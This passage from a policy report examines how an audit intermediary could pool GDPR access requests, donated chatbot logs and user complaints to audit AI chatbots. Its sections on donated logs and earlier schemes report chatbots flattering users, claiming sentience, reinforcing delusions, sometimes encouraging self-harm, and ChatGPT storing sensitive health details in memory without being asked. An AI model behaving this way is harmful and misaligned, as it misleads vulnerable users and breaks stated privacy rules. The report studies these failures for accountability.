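Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access by seeking data to clarify their employment status and collect evidence for lawsuits. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this in March 2021, holding that people do not have to justify an access request and that the drivers and their union could have a further interest in the data without abusing the right. The ruling supports requests with a collective purpose, but the court did not approve any particular scheme for pooling the data afterwards. It also gave the drivers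 only some of the data they wanted, partly because it found some of their requests too vague.

The drivers did better on appeal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber and Ola had to hand over particular items of the drivers' data and give a useful explanation of how some of their automated systems made decisions. The companies had invoked trade secrecy, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information altogether.

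In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. Turki reports that the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

These cases are of limited help to an audit intermediary. The drivers could demand an explanation of the systems because the GDPR requires one for certain solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Refusing someone work can be such a decision, but a chatbot's answer to a question about medicine normally is not. If an automated filter had suspended a member's account, that member's position would be closer to the drivers'. Most of the 40 complainants could expect a copy of their data but no explanation of how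 the model arrived at its advice.

The cases were also slow. The drivers went to court in 2020 and won their appeal in 2023, and few chatbot models stay in service that long. An intermediary could still sue to establish what a provider must disclose in future, but it could not rely on a lawsuit to produce evidence for an audit already under way.

### When a request counts as abuse

The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The main ruling on how this applies to a person's first request is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (*Brillen Rottler*, 19 March 2026).

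A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and requested access to his personal data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly subscribed to companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then demanded compensation. He claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal, and the local court asked the Court of Justice whether a first request could be excessive.

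The Court answered that it could, in some circumstances. The organisation has to show that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for compensation, and not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A court can consider whether the person had to supply the data, why they supplied it, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. Public information that the person made many earlier requests followed by compensation claims can also count against them.

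The judgment also limits damages. People can claim compensation when an organisation violates their right of access, but they have to show actual harm, which can include uncertainty about whether the organisation has processed their data. They get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause of the harm.

The 40 members' audit requests would not be abusive under this test, because the members used the chatbot for their own reasons, asked for records of what happened and did not set out to provoke a refusal. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, reports that the Court wants "excessive" interpreted restrictively, with a high threshold. The Court had already held in 2023 that a patient could have a free first copy of dental records even though the patient wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist.

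A provider could still argue that members' requests are excessive because the members want to test its product and have little interest in data protection. According to Inside Privacy's summary, a request may be excessive when someone uses the right for purposes other than learning about the processing and protecting their GDPR rights. But a member can want both to test the product and to learn how their data is handled. A member who wants to see what a chatbot recorded about their illness, and whether staff read it, is checking how the provider handles their data, regardless of what an auditor later does with the file.

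To lower the risk, the intermediary should keep audit requests separate from any campaign for compensation and never offer to withdraw a request in return for payment. It should also be cautious about recruiting people to open accounts solely to generate logs. Like the newsletter subscriber, these recruits would have supplied data mainly to request it, and an auditor could run the same tests without using anyone's access rights.

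### The Digital Omnibus

The rule on abuse may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the amendments as technical and as preserving the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. However, the proposed wording could make a real difference to access requests.

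Article 12(5) currently lets an organisation refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, "in particular because of their repetitive character", but the organisation must prove that they are. The Commission would extend this to access requests in which people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also require organisations to show only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret a law, would classify overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive too.

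The phrase about other purposes can be read in two ways. Under the narrow reading, an organisation must first show an abuse, and requesting logs for an audit is no more abusive than before. Under the broad reading, having another purpose is itself the abuse, so a provider could refuse any member who mentioned an audit. The Commission's examples favour the narrow reading. They include people who try to provoke a refusal so that they can demand compensation, people who want only to harm the organisation, and people who offer to drop a request in return for a benefit. But a provider could still refuse a request, and members would then have to argue about the meaning in court.

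Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have moved towards the test in *Brillen Rottler*. The draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), from June, drops the reference to other purposes. It would instead let an organisation refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the person asking has an abusive intention. This would suit audits better, although the draft applies the test to portability and the other data protection rights as well as to access.

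Two examples in the draft's recitals could still cause trouble. The first is an excessive number of identical or largely similar requests made solely to harm the organisation. If all 20,000 members sent the same template in one week, a provider would probably cite this example, though it would also have to show the intent to harm. Staggered requests that refer to each member's own conversations would be easier to defend. The second example is a request made to adversely affect a judicial procedure, which a provider might cite if one of the complainants were already suing it.

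The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the wording may have changed since June. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the proposal, published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the report as largely keeping the safeguards for people's data rights from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. That suggests resistance to the Commission's wording, but members of Parliament have since proposed many changes. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy for its *Ranking*.

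In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 12(5) therefore still applies, as the Court interpreted it in *Brillen Rottler*.

In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposed amendments to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports their conclusion that platforms would have had broader grounds to resist data requests. Uber, for example, could have argued that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer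 to get information from their employer.

This is a thought experiment by an institute that works for trade unions, and it cannot show how judges would interpret the new text. But its warning about purpose is convincing. The Amsterdam district court found no abuse by the drivers because their further interest in the data did not matter, and the Commission's wording would open that interest to dispute. The Council's June draft would leave less room for dispute, since a platform would have to prove abusive intent, not just a second purpose.

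### What members cannot demand

Even an uncontested request covers only personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. The model's weights, the results of internal safety tests, and a system prompt that the provider uses for every customer do not relate to any particular customer. Safety flags and experiment assignments are more likely to count as personal data if the provider stores them under a member's account.

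It is unclear whether a model's hidden reasoning counts as a user's personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By analogy, stored reasoning that describes a user as probably depressed should count as that user's data. But in 2014 the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A provider could argue that reasoning about how a drug works is likewise not personal data. Members who want these passages would have to ask for them and be ready for a dispute.

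A company may hold records from people it cannot identify. If a bank builds its assistant on another company's model and removes customers' names before sending their questions, the model's developer may be unable to tell who asked them. The GDPR then relieves the developer of most access duties unless the customer supplies information that makes identification possible. A member who used the bank's assistant should therefore write to the bank first.

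The Commission proposed to go further by stating that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's October position keeps the existing definition of personal data. If the Commission's version returned in the negotiations, more companies that hold chats under code numbers could argue that they have nothing to disclose.

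The copy a person receives must not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets, but a company cannot withhold everything on that ground. In a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. An auditor would have to wait for that decision and might never see the information.

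The same protection covers other people who appear in a member's records. A provider might black out the name of an employee who reviewed a chat, or remove another participant's messages from a shared conversation. Members also cannot request a stranger's history, so even 20,000 successful requests would produce no records of the chatbot's other users.

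## Collecting logs from members, and what donated logs have shown

Once members have their chat histories, the intermediary must collect them in a form an auditor can use. Researchers already do this through data donation, in which people get a copy of their records from a company and give it to a study. Two projects have together collected ChatGPT histories from more than 1,500 people, and smaller ones have collected logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them.

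### From recruitment to storage

Karnam and colleagues recruited their 300 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) describe a larger collection from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited through Clickworker, where people do small online tasks for pay, and obtained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people between December 2025 and February 2026. Their study of health advice probably used the same collection, since the average number of conversations per person matches.

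Participants consent before they upload anything. The Clickworker recruits learned that the researchers wanted complete histories, that a program on their own device would strip out names and contact details, and that the researchers would never publish raw conversations. They could withdraw, and had to confirm that the account was their own.

Each participant then asks OpenAI for an archive, downloads it and uploads it to the study's website. Half of Karnam and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR probably gave them no right of access, so the project relied on OpenAI offering Americans the same download.

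Removing identifiers takes more than one step. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's program ran in the participant's browser and deleted the account profile, names and email addresses before the upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which used the same data, describes a further step after the upload, in which software replaced names, places and phone numbers in the messages with placeholders. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella still treat the text as sensitive because people describe their jobs, families and life events in ways that no automatic method reliably catches.

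Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a chatbot gave someone in crisis an emergency number for the wrong country, an auditor could not detect the error once software had removed the person's location. An intermediary could ask members to keep their original files so that it can request them if a redacted passage turns out to matter.

Donors usually fill in a short survey when they upload their logs. Researchers ask about age, gender and habits, but an intermediary could also ask what happened after a conversation. The files then go to secure storage. Karnam and colleagues will delete theirs within three years of the project's end.

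Researchers can't read 200,000 conversations themselves, so they use a language model to label them and then check a sample by hand. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reasoning that OpenAI already had the chats. That would be a poor choice for an intermediary, because sending selected chats to the provider's own model could reveal which chats the intermediary was investigating. Zaman and Hoque avoided sending chats to any company by running an open model, Llama 3.3, on their own computing cluster.

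### What a ChatGPT export contains

The archives that Karnam and colleagues' participants downloaded contained several kinds of file, and the researchers paid separately for each kind they wanted.

| Part of the export | Contents | Terms of donation |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | Name, phone number, email address and similar details | Not collected |
| Conversations | Prompts and replies, with conversation and message identifiers, creation time, model name and content type | Required, $5 |
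| Message feedback | Replies the user had rated | Optional, $1 |
| Shared conversations | A list of chats the user had shared with others | Optional, $1 |
| Other files | PDFs and images the user uploaded or ChatGPT generated | Optional, $3 |

Participants earned another $2 for the survey. An intermediary might find the feedback file more valuable than its price suggests, since a thumbs-down is a small complaint linked to a specific message.

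The conversation file also records some of ChatGPT's tool use, such as file search, image generation and memory saving. Each message points to the one before it, so an analyst can trace a tool's action back to the user's words.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because users can export a complete, timestamped history. Other chatbots may offer less, so an intermediary whose members use several chatbots would have to check each company's export before promising auditors comparable data.

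### InVivoGPT and ChatGPT's memory

Karnam and colleagues' dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, so it covers several generations of models. The public WildChat dataset has far more users, about 2.6 million, but nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Just 837 users would have met InVivoGPT's entry requirements.

Long histories let the researchers check whether ChatGPT's behaviour towards the same people had changed as OpenAI replaced its models, which an auditor cannot do by testing only the current system. The share of messages in which ChatGPT presented itself in human terms rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024, while the share of turns in which participants treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. ChatGPT also became more likely to lead the conversation. After the release of GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which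 the participant followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

The first result is easier to attribute to the models. Karnam and colleagues found similar rates across topics, so a change in what people discussed is unlikely to explain it. However, their test for human terms was broad and included ordinary uses of "I". The rise in followed suggestions could partly reflect changes in how participants used ChatGPT, because they followed suggestions most often when they treated it as a companion, which they did more over time. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones 83% of the time for ChatGPT's human-like language and 75% of the time for suggestions.

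Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used the histories of 80 InVivoGPT participants to examine ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. They searched for the memory tool's confirmation messages and traced each one to the prompt that triggered it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 people. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a user message containing a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT apparently created the rest without being asked, though a keyword search will miss requests phrased in other ways.

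According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. About 7% of the entries, or roughly 140, contained data in the GDPR's most sensitive categories. Even if all 84 explicit requests had produced such entries, ChatGPT would have saved more than 50 without being asked. The count is rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

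An auditor who typed an invented illness into a new account might learn that ChatGPT can break the policy, but not how often it does so with real users. In the donated histories, 35% of participants had health information in ChatGPT's memory.

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the memories were accurate. Their headline figure is that 84% are directly grounded in what users said, but they measured this by matching words in each memory against everything the user had written, and a long history will contain many of those words by chance. A language model that judged meaning rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased by the user and 4% as unsupported.

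Zaman and Hoque repeated the main test on 7,051 memory entries from the four-country collection and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of them without a user's request. The test could probably not be repeated on newly donated exports, because OpenAI has since made a memory summary the default and, to Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, the export no longer contained the individual entries as of September 2026. Members could still try to get the entries through an access request. An intermediary that had collected exports regularly would have the old entries and would have noticed when they disappeared from the export.

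### Conversations that reinforced delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, believing, for example, that the chatbot was conscious or that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The participants were found through a survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

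The researchers excluded eight logs that were not in English, along with image files and other logs that were hard to process. An intermediary should therefore ask members for the original export, even if they offer screenshots. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 labels for messages, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

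Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones, which suggests that an intermediary should not send an auditor unchecked labels on serious matters. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts, a third of cases and 17%. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the authors may have confused the two rates.

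In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots influence each other. They labelled 390,447 messages from 19 people according to whether each one endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model to predict the next label. In the model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. There are four effects to estimate, because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's.

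The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's effect on users took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, taking 2.5 turns to halve. By the model's estimates, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds, on average, that its next message would be delusional.

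This makes it less plausible that the chatbots merely echoed their users, but it does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A worsening illness, for instance, could affect both what a person writes and how the chatbot replies. An experiment could separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical.

The two papers almost certainly describe the same 19 people. Their message totals differ by 0.3%, the researchers recruited through the same channels, and Mehta and colleagues refer readers to the other paper for a fuller account of the conversations. Moore and colleagues also mention separate interviews with many of their participants. An auditor should count all this work as evidence from one small group.

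The logs are still useful for studying whether a chatbot recovers after it has gone along with a false belief, which short tests cannot show. Testers can simulate a long conversation, but they have to guess how a deluded person would respond. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations to new models instead. An intermediary could supply those conversations with its members' permission.

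### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is the closest existing example of harmed users supplying evidence together. It brought together people with similar experiences, obtained their consent, removed identifying details from their logs and passed the logs to outside researchers. Moore and colleagues received no demographic information about these contributors. Journalists had investigated the events in some participants' logs, and their reporting supported those participants' accounts.

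But the project began as a support community, and neither paper describes it as a fiduciary. They mention no trust deed, no vote on which researchers may receive logs, and no legal duty to put contributors' interests first. A contributor who objected to a later use of their log could cite their original consent and, in some countries, data protection law, but might have no trustee to hold to account.

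A university ethics board reviewed the research, which gives contributors some protection. Such boards decide whether a study treats its participants acceptably, but they do not represent participants in negotiations with a provider or decide which audit would help them most.

The project also attracts people after something has gone wrong, so its logs are weak evidence of how the same chatbot treats everyone else. To become an audit intermediary, it would need rules on who controls the logs, a way for contributors to enforce those rules, and a comparison group. It already has the trust of people with serious complaints, which a new data trust would struggle to gain.

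### Companion chatbots

Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited both using donated transcripts, which let outsiders see conversations that the companies do not share. Users had donated 57 transcripts from Replika and 496 from Character.AI. The researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 47 from Replika and 98 from Character.AI.

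Most audits of such chatbots send them a prepared message about a crisis and grade the reply. Chu and colleagues studied how each service tends to respond to distressed real users over a whole conversation. They sorted users' messages into five categories, such as internal distress or a request for help, and replies into seven, such as advice, validation or pushback. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain observed choices, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was in each situation.

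The comparison conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to respond with advice or other practical help. Replika more often asked questions and expressed warmth, while Character.AI had no dominant style.

In the paper's controlled study, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went by. The donated transcripts could not have shown this decline, because most donors gave only one or two conversations. If members donated their full histories, an intermediary could look for the same pattern in ordinary use.

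The transcripts also lacked each chatbot's settings. Character.AI users can create their own characters, so a cold reply might come from the company's model or from a user's instruction to be cold. An intermediary should ask members to save the character's description with the chat. The model used to label the replies also missed about two-thirds of those in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. Chu and colleagues therefore treat their figures for such replies as minimums.

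### One donation or a standing membership

A university usually collects each person's history once. InVivoGPT stops in January 2026 and the four-country collection in February, so neither covers the models companies have released since. An intermediary could ask its members for a new export every three months. Because each export repeats the whole history, staff would use message identifiers to find the new messages and add only those.

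Regular exports would help the intermediary investigate the 40 complaints about medication. If the provider had updated its model a month earlier, the intermediary could check whether the same members had received safer advice before the update. It might also notice that a member had deleted some conversations since the last export, and should then ask the member whether to delete its copies too.

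If an intermediary collects chats continuously, its members will know from the day they join that researchers will see what they write. Karnam and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they know this. Some members might stop discussing their health, while others might provoke the chatbot in the hope of finding a fault. One-off donation largely avoids this problem. InVivoGPT participants had written most of their chats before they heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers would see theirs. The intermediary should record when each person joined, so that an auditor can compare chats from before and after that date.

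Members would also have to keep agreeing to share. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to reflect on a chatbot conversation soon afterwards, and again after related email activity. At the second prompt, it requested separate permission to collect their browsing from the period in between. An intermediary could use a similar prompt to find out whether a member had acted on a chatbot's advice. But a two-week study of eight volunteers is weak evidence of whether thousands of people would keep answering for years.

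Members may be more willing to continue if they get something in return. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people donated ChatGPT or Claude histories through a tool that showed them how their use had changed over time. An intermediary could offer a similar tool with little extra work, because it has to analyse the logs anyway.

The biggest difference may be who controls reuse. Other researchers have already used both large ChatGPT collections for new studies, none of which the participants voted on. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have set terms for future reuse. They publish labels for each conversation but not the text, and academic researchers can apply for part of the text for a stated purpose. Applicants must sign an agreement not to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it commercially, and the researchers' university reviews the agreement.

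These terms protect participants but would exclude many auditors. METR, for example, is not an academic institution, and a commercial audit firm would not meet two of the terms. Mehta and colleagues plan to release only yes-or-no labels, which would let an outsider rerun their statistics but not check whether a message was labeled correctly.

An intermediary could adapt the four-country agreement by opening it to any auditor its trustees or members approve. Each release would specify the audit, the conversations included and a deletion date, and a member could refuse one audit without leaving the intermediary.

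## Turning complaints into evidence about a system

A log shows what a chatbot told one person. To learn whether the system has a fault, someone has to gather many people's accounts and work out what they have in common. Dai and colleagues call this aggregated individual reporting. People report on an evaluated system, such as a particular chatbot. The affected population is everyone who could report, which can include users' relatives as well as users. An administrator collects the reports and decides what to do.

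The scheme has three parts: people report specific experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain results lead the administrator to act. For example, an intermediary could promise to call in an auditor once ten members have reported the same dangerous advice within a month. Existing schemes for AI usually stop at reporting. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, and bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults, tend to deal with each report separately. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme with all three parts in mainstream use for AI.

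If a provider runs such a scheme itself, it knows when it changed the model and can look up further records and fix the fault. But it can also define the problem narrowly or withhold the results. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Eight said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others', and one attributed this to users' "yelling power". Several also feared that users would post the worst outputs on social media.

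An intermediary is a third-party administrator, so it has less reason to favour profitable customers or hide bad results. But it knows little beyond what the reports contain. It has to ask for the date, the model name and the consequences when a member complains, because it cannot look them up later. It also cannot change the chatbot, so it can only publish its findings, support a legal claim, or take the evidence to an auditor or regulator.

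### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

The number of complaints alone doesn't show how common a problem is. Forty complaints about medication could come from 40 bad answers or from 4,000, depending on how many of the people affected complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that does not require knowing how many do. The test divides a group's share of the reports by its share of the reference population, and flags the group if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, β.

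Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the complaints about medication, which is 1.75 times their share of users. They may be harmed more often than other users, or they may be more likely to complain.

The two explanations are linked by simple arithmetic. A group's complaints per user equal its harms per user multiplied by its complaints per harm. Dividing this by the same product for all users gives:

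*share of complaints ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting*

A group's relative risk is how often its members are harmed, compared with the average user. Its relative reporting is the number of complaints it makes per harm, compared with the average. Multiplying the two gives the group's complaint rate relative to the average. If that relative rate is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β/b.

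If people over 65 send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, meaning they are harmed at least 40% more often than average. If they might send up to twice as many, the bound falls to 1.75/2, or 0.875, and the complaints no longer show that they are harmed more often than average. The complaints don't show that the group is safe either, because its true risk could be well above the bound.

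An analyst therefore has to account for b when choosing β. To detect a relative risk of 1.2 when b is 1.25, β should be 1.5. The analyst cannot determine b from the complaints alone, and so has to assume a value or find other evidence for it.

With stronger assumptions, an analyst can use the same ratio to estimate what share of a group was harmed. Suppose that unharmed members complain as often as the average user, perhaps by mistake, and harmed members complain twice as often. If the group as a whole complains 1.5 times as often as the average user, then half its members were harmed, because 1.5 is halfway between the two rates. But the analyst would need to know both rates, and can't learn those from the complaints either.

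The test detects unequal harm, so it can miss a fault that affects everyone equally. If a chatbot gives all its users the same bad advice, no age group will report more harm than the others. But the groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing error. An intermediary could group users by model version, and might find that most complaints come from the minority who have the latest update.

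### Testing as complaints arrive

Seventeen and a half per cent of 40 complaints is only seven people. If the group's true share were 10%, chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in ten. An analyst could wait for more complaints, but delay could expose more people to harm, so the analyst would want to check the figures as they came in.

Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm. A conventional statistical test might have a 5% chance of one, but an analyst who repeats the test after every complaint adds another chance each time, and a false alarm becomes almost certain if the checks go on long enough. Checking many groups increases the risk further.

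Dai and colleagues adapt tests designed for continuous checking. One works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on whether each new report will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of users, and unfavourable if it is lower. A gambler at such odds has at most a one in 20 chance of turning £1 into £20, however long the betting lasts. If the analyst's money reaches £20, this is good evidence that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. With several groups, the analyst bets on each separately and raises the target in proportion to the number of groups.

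They tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They set β at 2, compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The test might have revealed this sooner, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

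The study had no data on mortgage complaints, so it simulated them from 2019 records of applications to three large American lenders. It counted a refusal as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain about a refusal, and in another they were the least likely.

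| Threshold (β) | Who was likeliest to complain | Average reports before the first flag | Average true relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | People with healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | People with poor finances | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test generally flagged groups that actually had a higher risk, even when many complaints came from people the lender had good reason to refuse. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

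The simulations also suggest that b can be large. Depending on the reporting pattern, the group with the most complaints per harm complained at 1.4 to 2.7 times the average rate per harm. The value of 1.25 in the worked example would have been too low in every case. An analyst who allowed for 2.7 would need a β above 2.7 to prove any excess harm.

An intermediary with 40 complaints could expect to detect only a very large disparity. When two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test also usually takes longer to flag the smaller one.

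### Finding the reference population

The vaccine and mortgage tests both relied on public figures for the whole population. The American government publishes vaccination rates, and federal law requires lenders to disclose data on mortgage applications. There is no comparable public record of who uses a chatbot. The provider usually has the best figures, but it may still have to guess users' ages.

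An error in a group's share of users can change the conclusion. If people over 65 were 14% of users instead of 10%, their 17.5% share of complaints would give a ratio of 1.25. With b at 1.25, the lower bound on their relative risk would fall from 1.4 to 1, and the complaints would no longer be evidence of excess harm.

An auditor could ask the provider for a table of percentages, such as the share of users in each country or on each model version. This table would be far less sensitive than anyone's logs and could be one of the auditor's first requests. If the provider refused, a survey could roughly estimate users' ages and languages, but it would be little help with model versions because many users do not know which one they use.

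The intermediary could also use its own members as the reference population. Only members can send it complaints, and it can ask their age and language when they join. If 2,000 of its 20,000 members are over 65, it knows the group's share is exactly 10%. The result would apply only to members, and extending it to all users would raise the problem of selection bias.

Complaints per user can be misleading when some groups ask more questions than others. People over 65, for example, may complain more about a system's answers on medication because they ask about it more often. An intermediary with members' logs could also calculate complaints per 1,000 health conversations.

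### What earlier schemes achieved

No scheme of this kind has yet tested a chatbot, but people have pooled complaints or records in several related cases.

| Case | Who gathered the evidence | Basis for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Nobody formally; users posted online | None | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| American vaccine reports | Government agencies | Vaccination figures | Researchers identified side effects and who was most at risk |
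| American consumer finance complaints | A government bureau | None built in | Companies answered individual complaints |
| RegretsReporter | Mozilla | Videos that volunteers watched | YouTube responded publicly but confirmed no change |
| FairFare | Researchers and a trade union | Fares and pay for the same trips | Organisers say it helped to pass a state law |

The ChatGPT case was the fastest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The small group of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) and released the update anyway.

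The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which OpenAI concluded had probably made the model more agreeable. People may give a thumbs-up to flattery that harms them, so ratings are a poor substitute for complaints that explain what went wrong. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

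VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the flattery also worried AI experts and former executives. Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter were a crude form of aggregation, because they showed that many people had noticed the same thing. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but their posts did not lead to a comparably quick change. Dai and colleagues speculate that Reddit's format emphasised individual stories, but also point out that the problem was harder to fix than the flattery, which OpenAI could remove by restoring an earlier model.

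The two American government schemes differ in what officials do with the reports. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which supplied the myocarditis data, exists to find side effects that occur unusually often. Doctors' case studies first raised the suspicion about myocarditis, and analysis of the pooled reports then helped show who was at risk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from it. The bureau has said complaints inform its enforcement work, so they may have had more influence than is publicly visible. An intermediary that only forwarded complaints to a chatbot's provider would probably help some members but learn little about the chatbot.

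RegretsReporter was a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers 3,362 reports from July 2020 to May 2021. About 4% of the 37,380 people who installed the extension filed those reports (1,662 people, according to the *YouTube Regrets* website). At that rate, an intermediary with 20,000 members might hear from only several hundred of them.

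Mozilla could calculate rates because it knew how many videos its volunteers had watched. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they had found by searching. The rate was 60% higher in countries where English was not the main language, although Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting could partly explain this. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change its recommendations.

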